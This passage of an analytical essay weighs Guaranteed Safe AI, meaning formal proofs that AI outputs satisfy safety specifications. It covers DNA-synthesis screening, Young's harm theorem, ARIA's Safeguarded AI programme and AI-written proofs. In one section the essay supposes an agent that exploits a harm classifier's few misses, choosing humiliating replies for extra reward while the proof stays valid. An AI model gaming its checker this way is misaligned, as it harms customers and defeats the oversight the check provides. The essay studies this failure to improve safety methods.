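Critics object that nobody has adequate models for the most serious harms. Engineers verified properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but those proofs did not cover the landing. Biologists can't simulate a human body well enough to predict everything a new virus would do to it. A model of misinformation would have to include everyone who might read a message and how they would interpret it.

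One answer is that a world model can be cautious without being precise. It can allow for a range of human behaviour, and the verifier can check that the system stays safe throughout that range. The water tank's shield did this for the amount of water that users might draw off. The approach works when the cautious model still permits useful actions. An electricity grid may be controllable for every plausible level of demand, but a model that allows for every possible customer could rule out nearly every reply to them.

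Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous AI only has to predict the results of one plan, whereas the verifier's model has to be accurate for every plan the AI might propose. The AI's own model may also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

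Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI have one remaining reply, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and it is a good reason to write the model down. But the assumptions may still be wrong, so a proof about an uncertain model doesn't justify the word "guaranteed".

### A harm that a machine can check

Whether a safety proof is feasible can depend on the choice of specification, as the dispute over DNA synthesis shows. Machines that make custom DNA for laboratories could, in principle, also make parts of a dangerous virus. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) criticizes a proposal to require proof that these machines' output is safe for humans. According to Hatfield-Dodds, such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what all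 the DNA in humans does.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a broad and a narrow version of the idea. The broad version would reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxic substance, and it needs a model of how molecular structure leads to disease. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to this version. The narrow version is to build a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It needs a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body.

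A list of forbidden sequences has gaps, like the list of insults. Most amino acids can be encoded in DNA in several ways, about three on average, so a protein with 100 amino acids has roughly 3^100, or 5 × 10^47, possible DNA sequences. A program can translate each order into a protein before comparing it with the list, but a slightly altered protein might not match the list and still be dangerous. A biosafety board could instead list the permitted sequences. This closes the gap because the machine would reject everything else, but it would also reject harmless new sequences that researchers need.

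The company could not write a similar list for humiliation, for the reasons in the table.

| | Making DNA that is not on the permitted list | Humiliating a customer |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker reads | A string of four letters | The reply, the earlier messages and who can see them |
| What the world model must predict | Whether the machine makes only what was ordered | How this customer will take the reply |
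| How people settle a disputed verdict | They look at the list | They discuss it, and may still disagree |

The biosafety board's members may also disagree about what belongs on its list, but they can decide on each sequence before the machine runs, and the check is exact from then on. The company could approve a fixed set of replies in the same way, but its agent could then do little more than choose among them. Some defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI concede that chatbots are a poor fit, because language is too open-ended to specify, and they recommend the approach for power grids, supply chains and secure software.

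Ruling out a few serious harms is still valuable. For example, a proof that a machine can't make smallpox would matter a great deal even if it covered no other danger. The proof would have to include the hardware, because otherwise someone could bypass the program that checks the orders.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection is that the framework moves the safety problem without solving it. A developer still has to show that the world model matches reality and that the specification captures what people want. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels, with a substantial gap between each and the next. For the refund program, they are:

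1. The property that matters, which is that the company doesn't lose money on large refunds nobody approved.
2. The specification, which is the rule about amounts above $500.
3. The implementation, which is the program.
4. Reality, including the payments in pounds.

A proof closes the gap between the second level and the third, but it can't show that $500 was the right limit or that the model included every currency.

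Hatfield-Dodds also argues that large neural networks are far too big for verification tools. The verifier can avoid this problem by checking the refund program instead of the network that wrote it. This only works for outputs that a verifier can analyse, which include programs but not tactful replies.

Even if writing a formal specification only moves the problem, the problem can be easier to inspect there. Regulators and the public can read and dispute a written specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to decide how much risk it should allow. A manager can understand a one-line rule about refunds but not the billions of numbers in a neural network. Most of this advantage disappears for a rule about humiliation, because that rule would have to refer to another neural network.

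### What a learned specification proves

At level 4, a neural network supplies the meaning of a word such as "humiliating". This changes the statement that the verifier proves. The company wants to know that:

*In every future the world model allows, the agent humiliates no customer.*

With a classifier in the specification, the verifier proves that:

*In every future the world model allows, the classifier scores every reply below 0.5.*

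As with any learned judge, the second statement implies the first only if the classifier misses nothing.

A low miss rate may not help much if the AI searches for replies that earn a high reward. Suppose it considers 1,000 replies, of which 100 are humiliating, and the classifier passes all 900 acceptable replies and 5 of the humiliating ones. If the AI picks a passing reply at random, it humiliates the customer about 0.6 percent of the time (5 / 905). But if humiliated customers give up sooner and the AI earns more reward for short conversations, it may pick one of the 5 every time, and the proof about the classifier's score would still be valid.

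Dalrymple and colleagues make this point with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at planning. They also warn that most data can't identify a person's preferences uniquely, even with unlimited examples.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also suggests defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. This gives the specification a clear meaning, but the world model then has to predict what those people would say, so the check would still depend on a learned judge, now in the world model instead of the specification.

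### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can fully capture harm, whatever the method. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain one is about the true label O, which is "harmful" or "not harmful". The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification I removes. Young's theorem is that some uncertainty always remains:

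I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof's first premise is that people define harm outside the specification. Its second is that a specification can't contain all the information about something outside it, just as a map can't contain everything about a territory. A perfect specification would determine every label, which contradicts the second premise.

The second premise assumes most of what the theorem is supposed to prove, and it is false in general. The company's refund policy also exists outside the program that enforces it. If 10 percent of requested refunds break the policy, the entropy of the correct verdict is:

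−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

A program that applies the policy exactly removes all 0.47 bits, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

The later paper *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) limits the theorem to concepts with H(O) > 0 and derives it from the data processing inequality, according to which processing data can't add information. This doesn't repair the proof. The refund verdict's entropy is also above zero, and the inequality shows only that the mutual information can't exceed the entropy, not that it must be smaller.

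Young's point about words with several meanings is stronger. One person may use "harm" to mean only physical injury, while another includes distress or lost money. Suppose the company's managers disagree about 20 percent of replies, and it picks one manager at random to give the verdict. On the disputed replies, the verdict is a coin toss. A specification that takes only the reply as input must leave an average of 0.2 bits of uncertainty per reply about the verdict, however much data the company collects.

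Even if the theorem were correct, it would not rule out partial specifications. A partial specification only has to describe certain harms, or a set of actions that are certainly safe, while a complete one has to label every case correctly. If the company's agent sent every conversation to a person, its rule would treat all replies alike and have no mutual information with humiliation, but the agent would not humiliate anyone.

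The same example is a problem for Young's proposed safety measure, the ratio I(O; I) / H(O). Young treats a lower ratio as more dangerous, but the agent that never replies scores 0. A checker that always gave the wrong verdict would score a perfect 1, because anyone could recover the right verdict by reversing it.

Young's own proposals leave room for partial specifications. In the first paper, Young suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. In the second, Young considers hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. Such a limit is a partial specification that can be checked without defining harm.

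### What Safeguarded AI became

Of the tests of the framework's ideas described here, the largest is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first. According to its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers that verify its outputs.

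Both plans have changed. In late 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning strand. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that many of the necessary AI capabilities would probably arrive soon without a dedicated team, and that the programme would more likely than not have chosen no team for the next phase. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the strand into tools for modelling and proof.

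In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which Ammann now directs, therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027. Its list of possible applications includes cryptographic software and vaccine supply chains, but no chatbots.

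Specification remains one of the programme's open problems. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. The programme is looking for ways to help people state what they want, find hidden assumptions, and combine the preferences of groups that disagree about acceptable risk. A way to combine those preferences would help the company more than a faster verifier would.

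### Cheaper proofs

AI has greatly reduced the work of formal verification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains why proofs suit language models so well. A proof may be hard to find, but a small, trusted program checks every step exactly and rejects any invalid proof, so the model can make mistakes and try again.

In a 2026 project, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify a safety check in Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organization behind the proof language Lean, the work took 27 working days, about a quarter of the estimated five to six months it would have taken without AI.

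Larger results followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof to establish key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the processor behaves. At 100 lines an hour, a person could review the trusted lines in 260 hours, while reading the proofs would take 65,000 hours.

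The small share of trusted lines doesn't show that specifications have become easy to write. AI agents can write very long proofs, which make the specification look small. In the proof for Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, a component of its cloud service, specifications make up much of the quarter of a million lines, according to *Isabelle/HOL*.

### Whether specifications have become cheaper too

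Software can sometimes produce a formal specification automatically if the rule already exists in another form. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software converted existing fuzz tests for 123 libraries into specifications. A fuzz test feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. The specifications required a proof that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a failure, and attempting the proofs uncovered hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

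A specification that forbids crashes is easy to write because nearly everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, but it covers little else. A library could return the wrong answer every time without crashing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs also apply only to 239 particular entry points into the libraries, in a modelled computing environment.

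Signal needed more demanding specifications, such as a guarantee that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. An AI agent wrote them with human guidance, but cryptographers had already agreed on what such properties mean.

Specification is still hard, even for software, when nobody has written the rule down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break a program's implicit rules and rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck is now specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the other projects support it.

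Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to help people choose between specifications, by finding cases that two candidates classify differently. For the company, a model could draft hundreds of replies that one definition of humiliation allows and another forbids, such as a polite correction in a thread that the customer's colleagues can read. In an afternoon, the managers would find differences that might otherwise take months of complaints to reveal. They would then have to decide whether the company should allow such a correction, which can't be settled by proof.
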